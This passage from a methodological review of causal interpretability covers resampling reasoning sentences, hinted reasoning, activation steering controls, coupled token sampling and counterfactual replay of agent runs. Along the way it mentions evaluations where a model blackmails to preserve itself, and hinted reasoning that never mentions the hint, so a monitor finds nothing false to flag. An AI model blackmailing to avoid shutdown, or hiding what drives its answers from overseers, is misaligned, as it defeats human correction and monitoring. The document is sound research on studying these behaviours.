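Let c be the reasoning up to the insertion and s the inserted sentence. As with replay, it makes no difference whether the model sampled s or a researcher typed it:

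P(blackmail | c, s sampled) = P(blackmail | c, s typed)

The equality still holds when s is chosen for its meaning, as long as the choice doesn't depend on what the model writes afterwards. Resampling therefore gives a valid estimate of that sentence's effect in that context.

For a meaning m, such as doubt, let π_m(s | c) be the probability of each sentence among the model's own expressions of doubt after c, and h_m(s) the share of each among the handwritten ones. The difference in blackmail rates is

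Σ [ π_m(s | c) − h_m(s) ] · P(blackmail | c, s)

where the sum is over all the sentences. The two methods differ only in which sentences they use. Those sentences can differ in fluency (how likely the model was to write them) and in content.

In the published examples, "Actually, I'm not sure about this" doesn't specify what is in doubt, while "However, that's speculative" rejects the idea the model has just proposed. A filter based on similar meaning treats both as doubt, but the second may belong to a change of plan that was already under way. The model is also most likely to produce such sentences at points where it is close to changing its plan. If the researchers had to skip positions where no sample had the right meaning, the resampled insertions would be concentrated at those points, and part of their advantage would come from their position.

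Two results suggest that fluency isn't the whole explanation. Macar and colleagues gave an AI agent access to the model's token probabilities and had it write insertions, but these still worked less well than resampled sentences. They conclude that matching the model's distribution matters more than raw probability, but a difference in content could also explain the result. Lanham and colleagues found that paraphrasing the reasoning left performance about the same, although they tested an older model on multiple-choice questions.

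A direct control would vary fluency and content separately, with four insertions at each position:

| Content | Wording the model finds likely | Wording the model finds unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| General doubt | A sampled sentence that judges rate as no more specific than the handwritten one | The handwritten sentence |
| Doubt about a particular plan | The resampled sentence | A paraphrase of the resampled sentence that makes the same claims |

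The researcher would calculate each sentence's surprise to confirm that the columns differ, then sample about 100 rollouts from each insertion and compare the final outcomes. Judges should rate the content without seeing what the model wrote next. If the paraphrase works as well as the resampled sentence, content explains the advantage. If it works no better than the handwritten sentence, fluency explains it. Nobody seems to have run this comparison yet.

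For now, a failed handwritten edit is poor evidence that a model's reasoning doesn't affect the outcome. A successful resampled edit shows that a particular sentence can change the outcome, but not that every expression of doubt would.

### Moving hinted reasoning to a prompt without the hint

Resampling can also help explain influences that a model doesn't mention. Macar and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B. They chose 40 questions on which the hint made the model choose the hinted answer at least 10 percentage points more often. For each, they picked one trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

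They then copied the first sentence of the trace into a prompt without the hint, let the model finish 100 times, and repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three and so on. Here the hint can affect the answer only through the copied text. The more text they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The researchers call this *nudged reasoning* and argue that the hint slightly biases many choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to backtrack. Across all the traces they collected, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had a hint.

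But the gradual increase could occur even if the hint had no effect on the reasoning, because the researchers chose traces that ended in the hinted answer. Take traces written without any hint, and let pᵢ be the probability of ending in B after the first i sentences. Averaged over all traces, pᵢ stays at its starting value p₀. Among those that end in B, the average is

E[pᵢ | B] = E[pᵢ²] / p₀ = p₀ + Var(pᵢ) / p₀

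As the traces move towards different answers, the variance in their chances of ending in B grows, so the average chance among those that do end in B rises. Suppose the model chooses B 20% of the time, and halfway through, 40% of traces have a 50% chance of ending in B while the others have none. All the traces that end in B come from that 40%, so their average chance has already risen from 20% to 50%.

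A suitable control would apply the same procedure to unhinted traces that ended in the same answer. Another would transplant hinted traces regardless of the answer they reached, and compare the rate of B with the ordinary rate for the unhinted prompt. The result for "Wait" comes from the full collection, so it avoids this problem and is better evidence that the hint changes the reasoning.

Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, used the transplant method with a model of the same type. Their prompts contained either a fabricated clinical claim or a bare assertion that a wrong answer was correct. They analysed 40 traces that gave the wrong answer without mentioning the misleading text, and sampled 30 answers at each cut. The probability of the wrong answer typically reached 50% when the fraction of the trace completed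 was 0.35 with a fabricated claim and 0.72 with a bare assertion.

They acknowledge that they had no matched control from clean traces, so the later rise may partly reflect how models ordinarily settle on an answer. Selection less easily explains the difference between the two kinds of cue, because it affected both, but there were only 20 traces of each kind.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful even if it doesn't mention the hint. Its test replaces such reasoning with three dots and counts the reasoning as faithful if the answer changes. Macar and colleagues similarly describe hinted reasoning as genuine but biased. If they are right, someone monitoring the reasoning may find no single false statement to flag.

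### Fewer rollouts and other comparisons

Macar and colleagues say the main limitation of their method is the amount of computation it needs. The traces in *Thought Anchors* average 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. Sampling 100 continuations from every sentence of a trace that long would take about 30 million tokens, if the average continuation is half the length of the trace. This makes the method better suited to research than to monitoring a model in use. The experiments also cover only a few prompts, so they don't show how self-preservation affects models in other situations.

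Resampling each trace only a few times and pooling similar sentences across many traces can reduce the computation needed. Macar and colleagues did this with Qwen3-8B on the task of deciding whether to interview job candidates. They collected 500 traces for each combination of résumé and name, resampled once from each sentence, and averaged the change in the interview rate over groups of similar sentences. For one résumé, remarks that the question was whether to interview the candidate raised the rate by 7.5 percentage points. For another, remarks that the candidate was bilingual lowered it by 5.9 points. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a rejection 99% of the time but had almost no effect, because the earlier reasoning had already determined the decision.

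The sentences also helped explain the bias in the model's decisions. Those that appeared more often for candidates with names typical of Black women than for those with names typical of white men tended to favour an interview (a correlation of 0.25), which matched the direction of the bias. In a separate regression, the presence of these sentences accounted for an average of 77.5% of the effect of the name. The regression didn't use resampling, so that figure describes an association.

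Limiting the length of the continuations also saves tokens, but it can mislead, because a model may start to succeed at some point in a trace only because the remaining work now fits within the limit (Bulut 2026, *It's the Problem, Not the Path*). The proper comparison is a fresh attempt with the same total number of tokens. Among 178 pairings of a mathematics problem with one of two small models, only one met the study's criteria for a prefix whose value fresh computation couldn't match. Continuing from the model's own prefix still beat a fresh start in all nine exactly matched comparisons, so the earlier reasoning did save work. The criticism applies mainly to difficult problems with tight limits, and much less to experiments where every rollout runs to the end.

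Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, return to a fixed response to avoid the variation between samples. They change the prompt, for example by adding a suggestion, and measure how the probability of each token in the response changes. They then train a module to edit the residual stream so that the model, given the original prompt, makes the same predictions as it did with the changed one. This recovered the altered behaviour better than training the module to copy activations. The method can help locate where a suggestion acts even if the model never mentions it. But because the response is fixed, the comparison can't show how often the suggestion would change the model's answer.

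## Designing a causal test on live generation

An on-policy causal test, in which the researcher intervenes while the model is writing, has five steps:

1. Use recordings to choose a component or direction.
2. Write down the predicted change in behaviour.
3. Fix the outcome measure and the dose, meaning the strength of the intervention and the tokens it covers.
4. Generate fresh rollouts with and without the intervention, on prompts that played no part in the first step.
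5. Compare the result with those of control interventions.

Suppose a researcher suspects from recorded activations that a vector at layer 40 makes a chatbot refuse requests. Without steering, the chatbot refuses 10% of harmless requests about locks, tools and chemicals. The researcher predicts that adding the vector with strength 4 at every token of the reply will raise this to 20%. A judge who doesn't know which replies were steered will count a reply as a refusal if it withholds what the user asked for.

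The researcher should choose the layer, strength and definitions before running the test, because trying many options makes a false positive more likely. If 20 settings have no effect and each independently has a 5% chance of appearing to work, the chance that at least one appears to work is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

### Controls

Adding any large vector can disrupt a model enough to change its replies, so the first control is a random direction of the same length, added at the same layer and tokens. The test needs more than one of these. If the refusal vector were no different from 19 random ones, it would still have the largest effect 1 time in 20. Activations also vary much more in some directions than in others, so a random direction may be too weak a control. For a stricter one, the researcher can shuffle the labels "refused" and "answered", recalculate the difference of means and scale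 it to the same length.

A claim about location needs a second control, an equally strong edit at other layers or heads. The edit may work just as well there, as Wang and Veitch often found when they edited random heads instead of the selected ones. The researcher should calculate a new vector from the activations at each location, since a vector from layer 40 may fail at layer 20 only because the two layers represent refusal differently.

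A dose curve shows how the effect changes with steering strength, for example at −4, −2, 0, 2, 4 and 8. If the vector controls refusal, small doses should have small effects and negative doses should reduce refusals. If the behaviour falls whatever the direction, as in one scenario of the forum experiment on cheating, the cause is probably general disruption. The run at strength 0 should use the same steering software as the others, to show any change caused by the software itself.

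The last control is a check that the text stays coherent. Discarding broken replies can create a false effect. If the unsteered chatbot gives 10 refusals and 90 answers, and steering's only effect is to turn half of the answers into gibberish, then discarding the 45 broken replies leaves 10 refusals out of 55. The refusal rate appears to rise from 10% to 18%, close to the predicted doubling. The researcher should keep every reply and report the rates of refusals, answers and broken text separately.

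### How many rollouts

Let p₀ be the refusal rate without steering and p₁ the rate with it. For a test at the usual 5% significance level with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists), the number of rollouts needed in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [ p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁) ] / (p₁ − p₀)²

Detecting a change from 10% to 20% takes 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01, or about 200 samples per group. Detecting a change from 10% to 15% takes about 680 per group, and a change from 10% to 12% takes about 3,800.

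These figures treat the rollouts as independent, which is right for a claim about one prompt. A claim about harmless requests in general also depends on how much the effect varies between prompts. If the effect has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across prompts, a test on 10 prompts has a standard error of at least 4.7 points, however many rollouts each prompt gets. With 200 prompts, this minimum falls to 1.1 points. Using many prompts with one or two rollouts each is therefore usually better than using a few prompts with many rollouts each.

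### Shared random numbers

Some of the difference between two groups of rollouts is luck in the sampling. To reduce it, the researcher can give the steered and unsteered model the same luck. The *Gumbel-max* construction makes this possible by separating the model's probabilities from the random noise. If pₜ is the probability of token t, the sampler chooses

token = argmaxₜ ( log pₜ + Uₜ )

where each Uₜ = −log(−log rₜ) and each rₜ is a separate random number between 0 and 1. This selects every token with exactly its probability pₜ. For a matched pair of rollouts, the software uses the same values of Uₜ at the same position in both.

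Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, give an example in which a model assigns token A a probability of 0.6 and token B 0.4, and the sampler picks A. If an intervention raises A to 0.7 and lowers B to 0.3, sampling again with the same noise must give A. In general, the choice can change only to a token whose probability has risen relative to that of the original choice.

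They also warn that reusing a random seed may not be enough. If the model continues from the middle of a reply, a restarted sampler generates the first new token with the noise used for the first token of the original reply. Their method therefore saves the random number generator's state at every position.

In one test, Llama 3 8B wrote a story about Captain Lyra, and the researchers changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence. When the model regenerated the rest with new sampling noise, the story diverged from the original after a few tokens. With the original noise, it stayed the same for longer but still ended differently. Reusing the noise removes some of the random variation between the two stories, but the edit can still affect everything that follows.

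Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, calculated how much this saves when comparing two models. Let R₀ and R₁ be the outcomes of a matched pair, 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. Then

Var(R₁ − R₀) = Var(R₁) + Var(R₀) − 2 Cov(R₁, R₀)

With separate noise, the covariance for a given prompt is zero. With refusal rates of 10% and 20% and a correlation of 0.5, the covariance is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.06, so the variance of the difference falls from 0.25 to 0.13. The required number of pairs is 7.85 × 0.13 / 0.01, or about 100, so the researcher generates about 200 replies instead of 400.

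In those 100 pairs, we would expect both replies to be refusals in 8, only the steered reply in 12, only the unsteered reply in 2, and neither in 78. The saving depends on a paired analysis, which compares the 12 with the 2. The correlation can't exceed 0.67 at these refusal rates, so even perfect matching would require about 70 pairs.

On multiple-choice questions in computer science, Corvelo Benz and colleagues needed 40% fewer samples with this method to compare Llama models of 1 and 3 billion parameters. The reduction reached 75% for very similar models but disappeared for very different ones. A lightly steered model is very similar to the unsteered model, so the method should suit small steering doses. It may help less with long replies, since the two texts can diverge early, leaving little correlation between their outcomes. A pilot of about 50 pairs would give a rough estimate of that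 correlation.

### What depends on the coupling

A rule for sharing noise is called a coupling, and many couplings leave each model's probabilities unchanged. Suppose that steering raises the probability of "I" as the first token from 0.2 to 0.4, lowers "Sure" from 0.4 to 0.2, and leaves "Well" at 0.4. Whether a reply that began with "Well" would have begun differently under steering depends on the coupling.

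| Coupling | Pairs with the same first token | "Well" replies that change |
|---|---|---|
| One random number, with the tokens arranged along a line in the order "I", "Well", "Sure" | 60% | 1 in 2 |
| Gumbel-max | 73% | 1 in 6 |
| Maximal coupling, which makes the tokens match as often as possible | 80% | none |

Steering makes "I" twice as likely under all three couplings, but they give different answers about what would have happened to a particular reply, and no experiment on the model can settle which is right. Chatzi and colleagues point out that the token probabilities don't determine the counterfactual text without a choice of sampling mechanism. A researcher can therefore report that steering raised the refusal rate by 10 points without naming the coupling, but needs to name it when reporting that steering changed 14 of 100 replies.

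The same applies to existing transcripts. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) infers the noise that could have produced an observed text, then generates the text the altered model would have written with that noise. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that this approach always raises the probability of the observed token. Part of the similarity between the original and the counterfactual therefore comes from the method.

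Coupling can even affect averages if a judge compares the two replies. When Corvelo Benz and colleagues had GPT-4o compare replies from six models, Llama 3.1 8B and its 8-bit version ranked joint first with separate noise, but the original ranked first alone with shared noise. Shared noise led to more ties between replies, which changed the win rates. Scoring each reply separately avoids this.

### Steered states that no prompt produces

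The main objection to live steering is that the activations may be unlike any that text produces, even though the text now comes from the model under study. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove a version of this in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, showing that a steered activation almost surely matches no activation that any prompt can produce. A prompt here is any text that fits in the model's context, including text the model could write itself.

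The proof compares the steered activation on one prompt, r̃, with the ordinary activation on another, r′. Both depend on the model's weights Θ, and they match only where

g(Θ) = ‖ r′(Θ) − r̃(Θ) ‖² = 0

The function g is *real-analytic*, which means that near every point it equals its own Taylor series. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve has no area. Finding one set of weights for which g isn't zero therefore rules out the first case. Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution then have zero probability of producing a match for a given pair of prompts. Because the number of prompt pairs is countable, the probability that at least one pair matches is also zero.

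Mishra and colleagues prove this for random steering vectors and for differences of means. They also show that if a vector is designed to force a match at one token, the activations almost surely differ at the next. The proofs assume smooth activation functions, randomly initialised weights, a finite number of training steps and exact arithmetic. They don't cover models whose numbers are rounded to a few values.

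The result is weaker than it sounds because it concerns only exact matches. A steering vector a billionth of the normal size would also satisfy the theorems, but it would almost never change a token. The distance between the steered activation and ordinary ones is what matters, and the researchers leave that for later work.

Their experiments on three models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters give some indication of how far steered activations are from those that prompts produce. For each activation, they tried every token in the vocabulary to find the one that produced it. This recovered the original prompt from ordinary activations but failed at the first token for every steered prompt. The search considered only prompts of the same length. In a separate test on Llama 3.2 1B, adding up to 64 examples of the behaviour to the prompt moved the activations further from the steered ones, even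 when the replies became similar. Prompting and steering therefore seem to produce the behaviour through different internal states.

An *interchange intervention*, also called activation patching, avoids part of the problem by inserting a vector from a real run, so its size and direction are ones the model does produce. The resulting combination of activations may still be unnatural. If a researcher copies one head's output from a question about explosives into a question about locks, every other head still carries information about locks. Copying the whole residual stream at every prompt position makes the later layers' activations for the prompt match the explosives run exactly, but this is little different from changing the question. A larger patch is more natural but gives less evidence about which component matters.

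How much the objection matters depends on the claim. A vector meant only to make a chatbot refuse can be used at any dose that leaves the text coherent, but one meant to explain ordinary refusals must have an effect at a dose within the natural range of the activations. The vectors Shih and colleagues tested had little effect at such doses. It also helps to produce the same change through text, for example with a resampled sentence, and check that the behaviour changes in the same way.

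### Reading the result

| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| The vector works, the controls don't, and the text stays coherent | An intervention on this direction at this location can change the behaviour on these kinds of prompt |
| Random directions work equally well | The model responds to disruption in general |
| The edit works equally well at other locations | The behaviour is controllable, but there is no evidence that it is located here |
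| The vector works only at unnaturally large doses | The vector can control the behaviour, but may not explain it in ordinary use |
| Removing the component reduces the behaviour, and equal-sized removals elsewhere don't | The model ordinarily depends on the component, at least on these prompts |
| No clear change | The effect is smaller than the test could detect, or one of the explanations below applies |

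A null result should come with a confidence interval. With 200 rollouts per group and a refusal rate of 10% in both, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −6 to +6 percentage points, which excludes a rise of 10 points but not one of 3.

Redundancy can also produce a null result. If either of two attention heads is enough to trigger a refusal, disabling one does not stop the refusal, although both contribute in ordinary use. The researcher has to disable both together to see their effect. A model with 1,600 heads has about 1.3 million pairs, so this is practical only for small groups of heads already identified from recordings.

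A null result can also mean that the intervention was too weak. Before concluding that a direction doesn't matter, the researcher can check in replay whether the intervention changed later activations or the probability of the first token. The researcher can also test a change that should certainly work, such as a system prompt telling the chatbot to refuse anything about locks. If the refusal rate still stays the same, something is wrong with the measurement. Finally, the model may have corrected itself after the intervention, as Llama 3.3 70B sometimes did under steering. In that case the null result is a correct estimate of the total effect, even though the component had an immediate effect.

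### Interventions on agents

Steering an agent can change its environment as well as its text. If steering makes a coding agent delete a file, every later command runs in a folder without that file. A test has to let the tools and environment respond to the agent's actions, and it has to start the steered and unsteered runs from the same state.

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, defines five operations that a researcher can apply to one step of an agent's run before letting it continue:

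- sample the action again from the same policy;
- force a particular action;
- replace what a tool returned;
- edit the context;
- change the policy from that step onwards, for example by swapping the model.

Steering an agent's activations from a chosen step is an example of the last operation. Mahale (2026) adopts all five operations in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* and relies mainly on the first, which by construction gives the agent only actions it might have taken anyway.

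Mahale rejects the simpler method of removing a step, arguing that it puts the system in a state it wouldn't normally reach. For instance, an agent might discuss a search result after the search has been deleted. To show how much such choices matter, Mahale adds that a claim about a model's internal circuit reverses for 73.2% of specification pairs, and that the ablation method is one of seven choices behind these reversals.

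The figure comes from an earlier study that didn't involve agents. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) searched GPT-2 small for the circuit it uses to work out which of two people in a sentence receives something. Each specification was a complete set of analytic choices, such as the search method, the type of ablation and the measure of success. Of 15,840 specifications, 7,561 produced a claim about which layers were mainly responsible and how many components were involved. Among pairs of these 7,561 specifications, 73.2% produced different claims. The most common claim (41% of the total) pointed to early layers, and the next most common (28%) pointed to late ones.

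The type of ablation explains little of this disagreement. Claims still differed in 70.1% of pairs of specifications that used the same type, compared with 59.4% of pairs that used the same measure of success. Some of the differences concern only the size of the circuit. When the claim named only the layers and the circuits were equally large, 27.1% of pairs differed. The study is a good reason to report results under several analytic choices. But it is weak evidence against removing steps from an agent's run, so the argument about unnatural states cannot rely on it.

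### New randomness after the changed step

Resampling a step creates a further difficulty, because the agent then makes all its later decisions again. Mahale illustrates this with an artificial chain of four steps, each with two possible actions, 0 and 1. Step 1 retrieves a piece of information, and step 3 acts on it, copying step 1's value 90% of the time and reversing it 10% of the time. Steps 0 and 2 are coin flips that affect nothing. The outcome is the average of steps 1 and 3. In the original run steps 1 and 3 are both 1, so the outcome is 1. Resampling each step changes the average outcome as follows:

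| Resampled step | New randomness afterwards | Original randomness afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0, irrelevant | −0.50 | 0 |
| 1, retrieves | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 2, irrelevant | −0.05 | 0 |
| 3, acts | −0.05 | −0.05 |

With new randomness, step 0 seems to matter as much as step 1, because restarting from step 0 also redraws step 1. Shah therefore selects the last step at which resampling has a statistically clear effect, which here is step 3. With the original randomness, the irrelevant steps have no effect and step 1 has the largest, so the rule is to select the step with the largest effect. The two rules selected different steps in 52 of 60 simulated runs. Shah's rule finds the point at which the outcome became settled, while the other finds the step whose own action made the most difference.

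An effect of zero doesn't prove that a step is irrelevant, even with the original randomness. In about one run in ten, step 3 reverses the value from step 1. In those runs, changing step 1 from 1 to 0 changes step 3 from 0 to 1, so the two effects cancel and the average stays at 0.5. Resampling a step also shows no effect if the agent always chooses the same action there.

Some failures require two steps to go wrong together. For these, Shah uses the *Shapley value*, which averages each step's contribution over the different orders in which the steps could be held at their original actions. In an artificial example where two steps were equally responsible, the method assigned them 0.44 and 0.45 of a total effect of 0.91. Both papers validated their estimators only on simple artificial chains. Shah's demonstrations used simulated tools, and Mahale planned a larger experiment but didn't run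 it.

The choice of coupling also affects how often two runs choose the same token. Mahale compared pairs of artificial token distributions that differed by 0.18, measured as half the sum of the absolute differences between their token probabilities. Maximal coupling chose the same token 82% of the time for any vocabulary size. Sharing a single random number produced a match 63% of the time in the best case with 32 tokens, but as little as 0.4% of the time with 100,000. Maximal coupling needs both distributions at every step, so the researcher must save or recompute those of the original run.

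### Restoring the environment

Saving an agent's files may not be enough to restart it from the same state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this on 24 saved states of a benchmark whose tools sometimes fail at random. They used a fixed rule in place of a language model, so any difference had to come from the environment. Five restored copies of each state always agreed with one another, but they diverged from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 states when tools failed 20% of the time.

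The snapshots had left out the current position in the stream of random numbers that decides when a tool fails. Once the researchers restored that position, all 24 states matched the original run. Comparing restored copies only with each other would have missed the error, as would checking the final score, which never changed. A researcher should therefore continue from the restored state without any intervention and compare that run with the original.

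It also matters whether an edit changes the agent's history or its environment. If an agent has deleted a file by mistake, a researcher can remove the mistake from the transcript and leave the file missing. This tests the effect of what the agent reads, but the transcript no longer matches the contents of the folder. Pakhomov and Nijkamp say that to measure the total effect of the mistake, researchers have to start the test before it happened or change the history and the environment together.

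Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *From Uncertainty to Action*. They took 1,864 runs by two agents, inserted a corrective message after each step except the last, and let the agent finish. With four types of message, this produced about 82,000 continuations. They call the messages steering, but they didn't edit activations. On one benchmark, measures of the agents' uncertainty identified failing runs moderately well, with an AUC of up to 0.73. The measures were poor at identifying the step where a message would help. The best of 14 had a median rank correlation of only 0.15 with the measured benefit of one type of message.

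Messages also lowered the scores of runs that had originally succeeded, by an average of up to 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. This may overstate the harm, because a successful run already has the highest score and a new continuation can only match or lower it, even without a message. Continuing the same runs without a message would show how much of the fall comes from running them again.

### What to log

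Most of this is impossible unless the software saved the right information during the original run. Mahale sets out twelve requirements for a record that supports causal tests. The ones that matter most for an experiment are:

- the order of the steps, and which earlier output each one used;
- the exact input and output of every step;
- a key for each random draw, calculated only from the run, the step and the number of the repetition;
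- the token probabilities at each model step;
- the versions of the model, software and hardware;
- any external information a tool read, and when;
- whether the effects of each tool can be undone;
- the rule that determines the outcome.

Planning for the random keys takes almost no effort, but nobody can add them afterwards. Saving token probabilities takes the most resources. A tool with irreversible effects, such as one that sends a payment, must not run again in a counterfactual test, and the record should include the point where this stopped a run.

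Mahale also wants the outcome rule to work without a language model, because variation in a model judge's decisions would add noise to every estimate. This is reasonable for outcomes such as whether a payment went through. For behaviours such as refusal or deception, researchers will usually need a judge, and should record which version they used and have people check a sample of its decisions.

### When replay is enough

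If the outcome is a single token, replay measures the intervention's effect exactly, because the model directly gives the probability that a chatbot's next word is "true" instead of "false", with and without the intervention. Sampling would only estimate the same probabilities with added noise. Replay is no longer exact if the model reasons in writing before it answers, because the intervention can then change the reasoning.

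Live generation is also unnecessary for questions about how a model reads. A researcher may want to know whether a model represents the author's mood while it reads a letter, or which heads connect a pronoun to a name. The letter is the right text to use, whoever wrote it. If the question is about what the model represents as it writes, an accurate replay of its own rollouts is enough.

Replay is also suitable for screening. Generative causal mediation ranked heads on fixed replies well enough to improve steering on average. A researcher with 1,600 heads can rank them all by replay, then test the top 20 and 20 random others during live generation. The random heads help show whether the ranking misses heads that matter.

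Finally, replay can be enough for small interventions over short spans. A researcher can calculate an upper limit on the total effect from cached rollouts, and this limit may already rule out a change of the size in question. If it doesn't, reweighting those rollouts gives a good estimate of the live effect, unless a few replies carry most of the weight.
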